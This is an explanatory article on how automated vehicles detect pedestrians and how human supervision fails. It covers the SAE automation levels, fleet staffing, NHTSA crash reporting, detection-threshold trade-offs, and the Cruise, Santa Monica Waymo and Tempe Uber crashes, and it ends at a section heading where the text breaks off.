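# Pedestrian detection and human supervision in automated vehicles: how both fail, and what prevents it

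## Who is supposed to watch the road

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. In most, the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a person stands by to catch its errors. That person may be the car's owner, a company employee in the driver's seat or somebody at a screen miles away. If the software fails to recognise or brake for a pedestrian, that person has to notice and act in the time that remains. In March 2018, neither the software nor the employee behind the wheel of an Uber test vehicle stopped it in time, and it killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. By the end of 2026, several thousand robotaxis (self-driving taxis hailed by app) ran with nobody at the wheel, while millions of private cars with driver assistance still relied on their drivers.

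### The levels of automation

Driving automation is usually described using six levels, from 0 to 5, set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles of the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. The definitions matter to pedestrians mainly because they establish who must watch the road and who must act when the system fails. *Automated driving*, an early summary sheet of the levels, had a column for each of these duties and called taking over the driving "fallback".

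At Levels 0, 1 and 2 the human driver does both. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, which most people know as driver assistance, can control both at once, but the driver must stay fully engaged throughout. SAE's chart for the public, reproduced in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), states that you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* makes the Level 2 driver responsible for supervising the system and for judging whether it is appropriate to switch it on.

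At Level 3 and above, hardware and software called an automated driving system (ADS) perform the whole driving task, including watching the road. At Levels 3 and 4, the ADS does this only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. A person in a Level 3 car doesn't have to watch the road but must be ready to take back control when the system alerts them to do so. Level 4 doesn't require such a person, so anyone aboard is a passenger. Level 5 is the same but has no limits on where and when the system can drive. The robotaxis now in service are Level 4 designs.

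An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system applies the brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent. SAE International's 2016 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* did not count AEB as driving automation because it acts only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. In an ADS vehicle, however, avoiding crashes is one of the ADS's functions.

The levels describe what a system's designers intend, which causes confusion. Under NHTSA's definition, a Level 4 prototype is an ADS "regardless of the presence of a safety operator", so the software in a test car is supposed to watch the road. But the company has put an employee in the driver's seat because it does not yet trust the software to do so, and that employee's work is much like a Level 2 driver's. To know who is watching, one has to know how the car is staffed as well as its level.

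### The people who supervise

The most common supervisor by far is an ordinary driver using Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA estimates that millions of vehicles have such systems. This driver has a steering wheel and pedals, supervises only one car, and usually has no training beyond what a driving licence requires.

A safety driver, whom companies also call a "vehicle operator", is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of an ADS vehicle and must take over when the system errs. Safety drivers have the same controls as ordinary drivers, and each is in charge of one vehicle, but they are paid to watch the road, and their employer chooses the route and shift.

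A passenger-seat monitor can stop the vehicle but has no ordinary driving controls, and so cannot steer around someone. Tesla used in-car monitors in its Austin robotaxis and then began to remove them. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that robotaxis were running without monitors in the car. Hurd (2026) pointed out in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* that this was literally true, but that the monitors were following in a separate chase car.

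Off-site staff do one of two jobs. In remote assistance, they answer the vehicle's questions or suggest a path while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, they steer, accelerate and brake over a data link. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that SAE does not regard remote driving as automated driving, since a human is doing the whole task. A remote driver can handle only one vehicle at a time, while a remote assistant can serve many in turn because each needs help only now and then. This is largely why a large fleet without safety drivers makes economic sense.

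At that ratio, a remote assistant does not watch the road the way a safety driver does. The software requests help when it detects a difficulty. If it misses a pedestrian altogether, it detects no difficulty and sends no request, so the assistant may learn of the pedestrian only after the impact.

### The main US fleets

The best-known fleets differ widely in who supervises them, and the available counts do not all measure the same thing. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported a recall on 30 November 2026 that covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Remote staff support these vehicles, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) noted that the company's reported plans to add cars will mean more such staff.

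The public register of automated vehicles in Texas is the nearest thing to a count of Tesla's fleet. On 25 November it listed 822 Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals, and 734 Model Ys, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. Tesla added 285 Cybercabs the next day, bringing the Cybercab total to 1,107. These figures probably overstate the working fleet in Texas. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged only 518 of the Cybercabs, and Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) warns that a registered car may not be carrying anyone. The register also leaves out Tesla's cars in Florida and California.

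Whether a human supervises Tesla's robotaxis depends on where they operate. Teslarati reports that Model Y robotaxis in Dallas have run around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat since 11 November. The Austin fleet seemed to be running unsupervised by August, though Bonk (2026) worded this cautiously in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, drivers still supervise the cars because of California's rules, according to Kothari in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

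Zoox, an Amazon company, designed its vehicle to run without a safety driver. It has no steering wheel or driver's seat, according to CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxi to Atlanta, with public rides still to come*. The public can ride in San Francisco and Las Vegas. In November, the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026) reported that only employees and their friends and families can ride in Santa Monica. The federal exemption that lets Zoox charge for rides is capped at 2,500 vehicles a year, according to *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026).

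Avride is closest to the older arrangement. When NHTSA opened a defect investigation into Avride's system in May 2026, the agency's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated the fleet at 200 vehicles and described an operator in the driver's seat during each of the crashes at issue. By November, the company had given more than 100,000 commercial rides through Uber in Dallas, according to Koetsier's *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you've never heard of* (2026). Its staffing may have changed since May.

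| Company | Vehicles | Who supervises | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 (30 November 2026) | Nobody in the driver's seat; remote staff | Rivers; Stumpf |
| Tesla | Texas register only: 1,107 Cybercabs (after 26 November 2026) and 734 Model Ys (25 November 2026) | Dallas: nobody in the driver's seat. Austin: apparently the same. Bay Area: a driver | Hale; Tesla Mag; Teslarati; Bonk; Kothari |
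| Zoox | Not stated (November 2026) | No safety driver possible in the purpose-built vehicle | Los Angeles Times; CBS News |
| Avride | About 200 (May 2026) | Operator in the driver's seat, as of May 2026 | NHTSA |

Companies are quickly moving people out of the driver's seat. Motional, a smaller operator backed by Hyundai, began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas in March 2026 with safety drivers behind the wheel and announced on 2 December that it was removing those drivers, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

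### Layers of protection

Several barriers can keep a software error from injuring a pedestrian. First, the sensors and software have to detect the person and predict where he or she is heading. Then the vehicle has to brake, through either the ADS or a separate AEB system. The human supervisor is another barrier, as are the company's rules on matters such as where the vehicle may drive, how long a shift lasts, who checks that the supervisor is paying attention, and whether AEB stays on. A pedestrian is harmed only when all of these barriers fail at once. They can all fail even with a trained person at the controls, as they did in the 16 Avride crashes that NHTSA is investigating, which mostly involved property damage.

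The appeal of layers is arithmetical. Call the rate of dangerous software errors *e*, and call the supervisor's catch probability *c*, the chance that he or she notices an error and corrects it in time. Errors that nobody catches then occur at the rate

*e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the supervisor catches 99 in 100. Hiring the supervisor then reduces uncaught errors a hundredfold, to one per million miles.

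The share of errors a given supervisor catches, *c*, can fall as the software improves. Suppose engineers cut the software's errors from one every 10,000 miles to one every 100,000, but the supervisor, who now sees almost nothing go wrong, catches 90 in 100 instead of 99. One error per million miles still gets through, so the pedestrian is no safer. Researchers call it automation complacency when people check a system less because they have come to expect it to work.

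Barriers can also fail together for a common reason. Darkness may hide a pedestrian from both a camera and a tired employee, and a company in a hurry may cut corners on both braking software and staffing. Multiplying the barriers' failure rates gives the correct chance that they all fail only if the failures are independent, and there are good reasons to think these are not.

How widespread the problem is depends largely on why *c* falls. If people stop checking any automation that works most of the time, every company that relies on a supervisor has the problem. If *c* falls mainly because of long solo shifts, poor alerts or lax enforcement, the problem is limited to companies that chose those conditions.

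### What companies have to report

Measuring *e* and *c* on real roads would take good data, and the main public source in the United States is NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. It requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. In a comment filed with the agency in April, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) called it the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind. The current version runs for three years from April 2025, and a company that fails to report faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

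The reporting rule covers a crash if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it began, even if the driver took over before impact. Companies have five days to report a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or any vehicle strikes a "vulnerable road user", which includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in wheelchairs. For ADS vehicles, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away, and companies must include lesser crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage in a monthly report. They do not have to file monthly reports for Level 2 systems.

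NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public page for the data, acknowledges the data's limits. Companies need not disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the files give crash counts but not crash rates. A company with a long list of crashes may just drive more. The Level 2 file is also incomplete, because private owners hold most of these cars and a manufacturer with poor telemetry may never learn of a crash. A manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data can look worse than a rival only because it learns of more of its crashes.

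Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. Readers would look in the narrative to find out whether the software detected the pedestrian and what the supervisor did.

Tesla's Cybercab shows how these limits combine. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), which the outlet drafted with AI and then edited, found four of the crashes in the ADS file and four in the Level 2 file. The Level 2 crashes involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers, and Tesla had redacted all four narratives. Tesla's robotaxi reports in the ADS file had risen from 22 in July to 43, which might reflect worse driving or just more driving. Tesla reports 3.11 million driverless miles with no injuries between January and mid-October,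 but this figure excludes miles with safety monitors aboard and miles in the test cars, so it cannot be used to calculate a crash rate across both files.

The order covers only crashes, which is its worst gap for the study of supervision. When a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian the software missed and nobody is hurt, the company has nothing to report. The federal files therefore contain some of the errors that supervisors failed to catch and none of those they caught, so nobody can use them to calculate how likely a supervisor is to catch an error.

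## How an automated vehicle detects a pedestrian and decides to brake

A supervisor matters only when the software makes a mistake, such as missing a pedestrian. Many times a second, an ADS senses the street, identifies the people in it, estimates where they are heading, and chooses a path and a speed. Each step relies mostly on the output of the step before, so if an early step misses a pedestrian, the later steps have nobody to brake for.

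### From sensor to brake

Cameras record colour and texture, so they are good for telling a person from a post, but they need light and do not measure distance directly. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points at known distances. It works day or night, though a person far away may return only a handful of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching. It works well in fog, but its image is coarse, and a person standing beside a parked van can be hard to distinguish from the van. Waymo's cars carry all three sensors, while Tesla relies on cameras.

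Darkness and obstruction are the main reasons a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian at this stage. In October 2026, Tesla extended its Austin robotaxi hours from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Elon Musk said the service could not yet run later because of pets, or "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). People are much bigger than kittens, but cameras have similar difficulty detecting someone in dark clothing on an unlit road. Lidar helps in the dark, but no sensor on the car helps much when a child is standing behind an SUV.

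Next, a neural network takes in the images and points and draws a box around each object it finds, with a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score too low. The network learns from labelled examples, and most people in them are upright, so someone lying in the road or crouching tends to score lower. The software can also miss people in crowds. It often draws several overlapping boxes around one person and then deletes all but the highest-scoring one, and in doing so it can delete the box around a child who is standing in front of an adult.

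Classification gives each object a type, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car, which the software uses to predict the object's behaviour. A person pushing a loaded bicycle doesn't fit neatly into any type, and the software in Uber's Tempe car kept changing its label for the woman before the car hit her. The software can instead be designed to avoid anything in the road that appears solid, whatever its label, but the car then also brakes for drifting plastic bags and clouds of exhaust.

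Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next to produce a history for each object, including its speed and direction. If a pedestrian passes behind a parked car, the software may drop her track and start a new one when she reappears. The new track briefly has no history, so the software registers her as a new object even if she has been walking steadily towards the automated vehicle's lane.

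The software uses these histories to predict where each person could be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. Predictions are weakest for rare movements, such as a pedestrian being knocked sideways by another car, because training sets contain few examples of them.

The planner then picks a path and speed that avoid the predicted paths. This step can fail even when every earlier step worked. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars around school buses. In one, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo had issued a software fix by the end of 2025, but most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after that. The agency opened an inquiry into the fix on 9 November, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*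 (2026).

Finally, the brakes need enough distance to stop the car. Suppose a car takes half a second to process what its sensors record and then brakes hard on a dry road, at about 0.7 g. It stops in about 48 feet from 25 mph and about 130 feet from 45 mph. Even if the software correctly detects a pedestrian 100 feet ahead, the car can stop in time only at the lower speed.

Some newer systems merge several of these steps into one large network that turns camera images almost directly into steering and braking commands. The same failures can still happen, but it is harder for an investigator to tell which step caused them.

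### Why most alarms are false

The software is never certain that there is a person in the way, so its designers have to choose how sure it must be before it brakes. Write *p* for the probability that a person is in the car's path, *M* for the harm of failing to brake for a real person and *F* for the harm of braking for nothing. Braking does less expected harm than carrying on when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

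If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability *p* that an object is a person is above about 0.1%. It would therefore brake for many things that are almost certainly not people.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fleet's software assesses 10 million objects and situations ahead of its vehicles, and in 100 of them a person really is about to be hit. The table shows three settings of the braking threshold.

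| Threshold | People caught | People missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 91% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 100 | 56% |

At the low threshold, the detector mistakes only one in 1,000 harmless situations for a dangerous one. Because harmless situations are so much more common than dangerous ones, 99 of every 100 emergency stops are still unnecessary. Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but increases the number of people hit from one to 20.

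Engineers have ways to make this choice easier. The car can ease off the accelerator when *p* is low and brake hard only when *p* is high, since a gentle slowdown does little harm. The software can also wait for a few more sensor readings before braking, which eliminates most false alarms, but a car at 45 mph travels 33 feet during a half-second wait.

Needless hard braking is dangerous mainly because the car behind may not stop in time. A fleet that protects pedestrians but constantly brakes for false alarms should therefore be rear-ended often. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, found that in two-vehicle crashes, other drivers rear-ended driverless Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. The 95% confidence interval extends from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the improvement could be chance, but there is no sign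 that Waymos are rear-ended more often.

### Who gets missed

Researchers test pedestrian detectors on street images in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians. The usual score is the miss rate, the share of labelled pedestrians for whom the detector produces no matching box.

Distant pedestrians are harder to detect because they appear smaller in the camera's image. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues (2012) calculated this effect in *Pedestrian Detection*, the paper behind a widely used benchmark from Caltech. In their camera's images, an adult 80 pixels tall was about 75 feet away, or 1.5 seconds at 34 mph. An adult 30 pixels tall was about 200 feet away, or four seconds at the same speed. Ideally, a car would detect people at the longer distance, but detectors of the time did very badly there. Cameras have much better resolution now, but a child two-thirds the height of an adult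 still has to be a third closer to appear as tall in the image.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added age, gender and skin tone labels to 8,311 images from public street-scene datasets and ran eight detectors on them. The detectors missed children, who are smaller, about 20 percentage points more often than adults. At night they also missed women more often than men.

The evidence on skin tone is less settled. A 2023 version of the same paper reported, to wide press coverage, that detectors did about 7.5 percentage points worse on people with darker skin, and worse still in dim light. The published version emphasizes age. Only 3,513 people in the images had skin-tone labels, against 20,115 with age labels, because pedestrians in street images often appear too small, or the image is too dark, to judge their skin tone. Lidar and radar do not record skin colour as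 a camera does, so a gap found in camera images may not carry over to a car that has all three sensors.

These scores don't measure how often a car will hit someone. The detectors were research models that worked from single images, while a car on the road captures many images of the same person. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames would miss her in ten consecutive frames only about once in 10 million times. But they aren't independent, because whatever hid her in the first frame, such as a dark coat or a parked van, is usually still there in the tenth. A benchmark can't determine the true rate, which lies somewhere between one in five and one in 10 million.

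Companies know much more about their own detectors than they publish. After a Waymo struck a child in January 2026, NHTSA asked the company how its cars "detect and classify children and groups of children". Waymo replied, but the answer is blank in the public copy.

Crash records do not show whether Waymo's cars see poorly at night either. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's driverless crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, but robotaxis may do more of their driving then. Nobody outside the company has the mileage by time of day needed to check.

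### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing Market Street in San Francisco, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car had barely begun to brake when it hit her at about 19 mph, and it stopped on top of her. It then drove towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries, which Teoh and colleagues think the dragging probably made worse.

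The fullest account is a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay stopped after some collisions and to pull out of traffic after others, since a stopped car in a traffic lane is a hazard. The software classified this collision as an impact to the side of the car, so the car pulled over. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified them as part of a person or tracked them, so the planner treated the road as clear.

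Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car had already failed before the impact. He argued that a careful driver would have slowed on seeing a pedestrian in the crosswalk ahead, and certainly on seeing another car hit her in the next lane. Cruise's car did not slow at either point. His criticism matters because a rule for what to do after a collision would have prevented the dragging but not the first impact.

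By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. That day, Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other agencies. The staff tried to show them the full video, sometimes over a faulty internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel described this as a plan to let officials learn of the dragging from the video. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

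The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a crash, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA over what it had failed to disclose. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

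The concealment was particular to Cruise, but other companies' cars may have the same blind spot. In late 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco killed a cat called KitKat. Video showed the cat under the stationary car for several seconds before the car pulled away. A woman was crouching beside the car at the time, trying to coax the cat out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). A cat is harder to detect than a person, and the two companies' software differs, but two years after the Cruise crash, a driverless car could still start moving with an animal underneath it.

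### The Santa Monica crash of January 2026

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, in clear, dry conditions, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), reconstructs what happened from video. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV.

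The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when she appeared. It braked but still hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, had no part in the car's attempt to avoid her, but called the emergency services afterwards and later gave the car directions to move to the side of the street.

Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it hit the girl. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is plausible because computers react faster than people, and if both brake equally hard, starting about 0.3 seconds earlier would account for the difference. But the comparison comes from Waymo's own model, and it starts when the girl appeared, with the car already going 17 mph.

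The more important question is whether the car should have been going that fast. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The distance needed to brake from 17 mph to 6 mph is enough to stop completely from almost 16 mph. By Waymo's own figures, then, a car travelling at 15 mph and braking just as promptly would have stopped before reaching her. An attentive driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might well have driven that slowly.

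NHTSA opened an investigation into roughly this on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency wants to know whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, how the software is meant to behave around school zones, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause by September. A Reuters report of 9 November, carried by The Straits Times, mentioned NHTSA's investigation but gave no outcome.

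### Do driverless cars hit fewer pedestrians?

Two bad crashes are weak evidence of how a fleet performs overall. Waymo is the only large operator that publishes enough data to compare the number of pedestrians its cars injure with the number human drivers would have injured over the same miles. Its cars have nobody on board to catch errors, so its record comes close to measuring how well the software performs alone.

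The main peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in 2025. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found a statistically significant reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo put the reduction at 92%.

Waymo has since updated the numbers on its website. Through March 2026, it counted six crashes with pedestrian injuries in 220.6 million miles, 93% fewer than the 81 it would have expected from human drivers. Chance matters with so few crashes. The usual 95% interval for a count of six runs from about two to 13, which puts the reduction between 84% and 97% if the figure of 81 is right. In September, Waymo (2026) extended the record to about 270 million miles and again reported a 93% reduction. The latest version of Waymo's site gives the reduction as 87 fewer crashes.

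The result therefore depends on the figure of 81. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then raises the injury figure because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Each adjustment is defensible, but together they have a large effect. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who used uncorrected police reports and covered the wider urban area, got 1.27.

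The IIHS study is the best outside check. Its researchers read the crash reports themselves and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that driverless Waymos crashed 68% less often than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Only one of the Waymo crashes involved a pedestrian, whereas the human rate would have produced about four. That is 76% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 97% fewer to 69% more, so the study alone cannot show that Waymo hits fewer pedestrians.

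The human crash rate in the IIHS study gives a stricter benchmark for Waymo. At that rate, 220.6 million miles would produce about 19 pedestrian crashes instead of 81. Waymo's six crashes would then be about 68% below the benchmark, with an interval from 30% to 88%. The two sources' definitions do not match exactly, and the IIHS rate is probably too low for the crowded streets where Waymo does much of its driving.

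Some critics told reporters that it is unfair to compare new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the gap mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking (AEB) works. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports this argument and one from Koopman, who said that safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. The first objection is right that Waymo's advantage would be smaller against new human-driven cars with good AEB. But the numbers compare Waymo with the drivers pedestrians actually face, and a pedestrian benefits whichever part of the car did the braking. Koopman's point is harder to answer, because the average can improve while a weakness in a particular situation, such as when a person is under the car, stays unfixed.

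Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) raises another common complaint, that Waymo's cars often travel empty between rides, which lowers injury counts because there is nobody inside to hurt. This distorts the total for all injuries but not the count of pedestrian injuries, since an empty car can hurt a pedestrian as easily as a full one.

The record also has no separate analysis of fatal crashes, because Waymo has not yet driven far enough for one, according to Clubic. In August 2026, a Waymo was one of the vehicles in a Dallas crash that killed a pedestrian, although it did not appear to be at fault, according to the Los Angeles Times. That crash would not appear in the current figures, which stop at the end of June and cover five urban areas, not including Dallas.

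There is no comparable evidence for the other fleets. Tesla reports no pedestrian injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, but that distance is too short to show that its cars are safer with pedestrians than ordinary drivers are. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers injure a pedestrian about once every 2.7 million miles. Over the distance Tesla reports, they would be expected to injure about one pedestrian, with roughly a one-in-three chance of injuring none.

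## The Tempe crash of March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90, a large SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental ADS. The ADS was driving, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's sensor logs, video of Vasquez and her phone records to show what the software registered and where Vasquez was looking in the seconds before the crash.

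The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg crossed from a wide median where decorative brickwork looked like a path, although signs there directed pedestrians to use a crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle's wheels had no reflectors.

The car's sensors still picked her up in good time. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The car carried a lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras, and the ADS logged no sensor fault during the trip.

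### The last six seconds

The table follows the car's log. "Label" is the type of object the software took Herzberg to be.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her. The software predicts no path for her. |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Lidar detects her. The software treats her as a new, stationary object. |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | The label changes, so the software drops her tracking history. It predicts that she will stay still. |
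| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | The label holds. The software predicts that she will travel along the lane to the car's left. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | The software drops her history at each change and switches between the same two predictions. |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | It drops her history again and predicts that she will stay still. |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | It predicts that she will travel along the lane to the left. |
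| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | It drops her history. She is now partly in the car's lane, and it plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | It predicts that she will be fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible. It recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the driver. |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The suppression ends. An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
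| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel, which disengages the ADS. |
| 0 | 39 | | The car hits Herzberg. |
| 0.7 after | 37 | | Vasquez brakes. |

The car slowed by about 6 mph as it approached Herzberg because its route included a right turn at the next junction, not in response to her.

Early coverage differs from this table in two details. According to METRO Magazine's summary of the NTSB's preliminary report, the system recognised the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and was not designed to alert the driver. The final report changed that time to 1.2 seconds and identified an alert at 0.2 seconds. Vasquez, who had already looked up, took the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert, probably too soon for the sound to have prompted her.

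### Why the software lost track of her

Uber's software predicted where an object would go by combining its recent positions with a "goal" that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. But each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. With only one position left, it could not detect that the pedestrian was moving.

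While Herzberg's label was changing, the software predicted that she would stand still. When the label held for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel up the road in the next lane, as a car or bicycle would. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, although she was walking across the road towards it the whole time.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even the correct classification might not have been enough. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still predict from someone's movement that they would cross mid-block, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian from one reading to the next. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking.

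Uber knew that people jaywalked. It trained safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and the drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Its cars had covered this route about 50,000 times. In a statement attached to the NTSB's report, the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75% happen after dark. Uber had tested at night, at up to 45 mph, with software that made no provision for pedestrians between intersections.

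Any detector might struggle to label a person pushing a bicycle, but discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions was a fault in Uber's design that the company later corrected. The error used up the time in which the car could have stopped easily. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away. Braking at about 0.3 g, which is firm but ordinary, would have stopped it in that distance.

### Why the car did not brake

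Uber's software handled ordinary braking by itself but followed special rules in an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so limiting it prevents abrupt braking.

When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. But the car did not alert the driver when the second began. At Tempe, the car covered about 61 of the remaining 73 feet during the delay.

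Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. It left the hardest decisions to the safety driver, who was supposed to recognise a real emergency without help.

After the pause, if the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe.

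By Uber's definition, an emergency already required more braking than the software was allowed to use, and after another second at nearly full speed it would require even more. Together, these rules meant that the software would always calculate that it could not avoid the crash, and so would never brake hard, unless the hazard moved out of the way or the car found a path around it. The NTSB accepted that a short pause might be reasonable in an experimental system, but objected to combining it with a rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, because that left the safety driver as the only protection.

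### What braking at 1.2 seconds could have achieved

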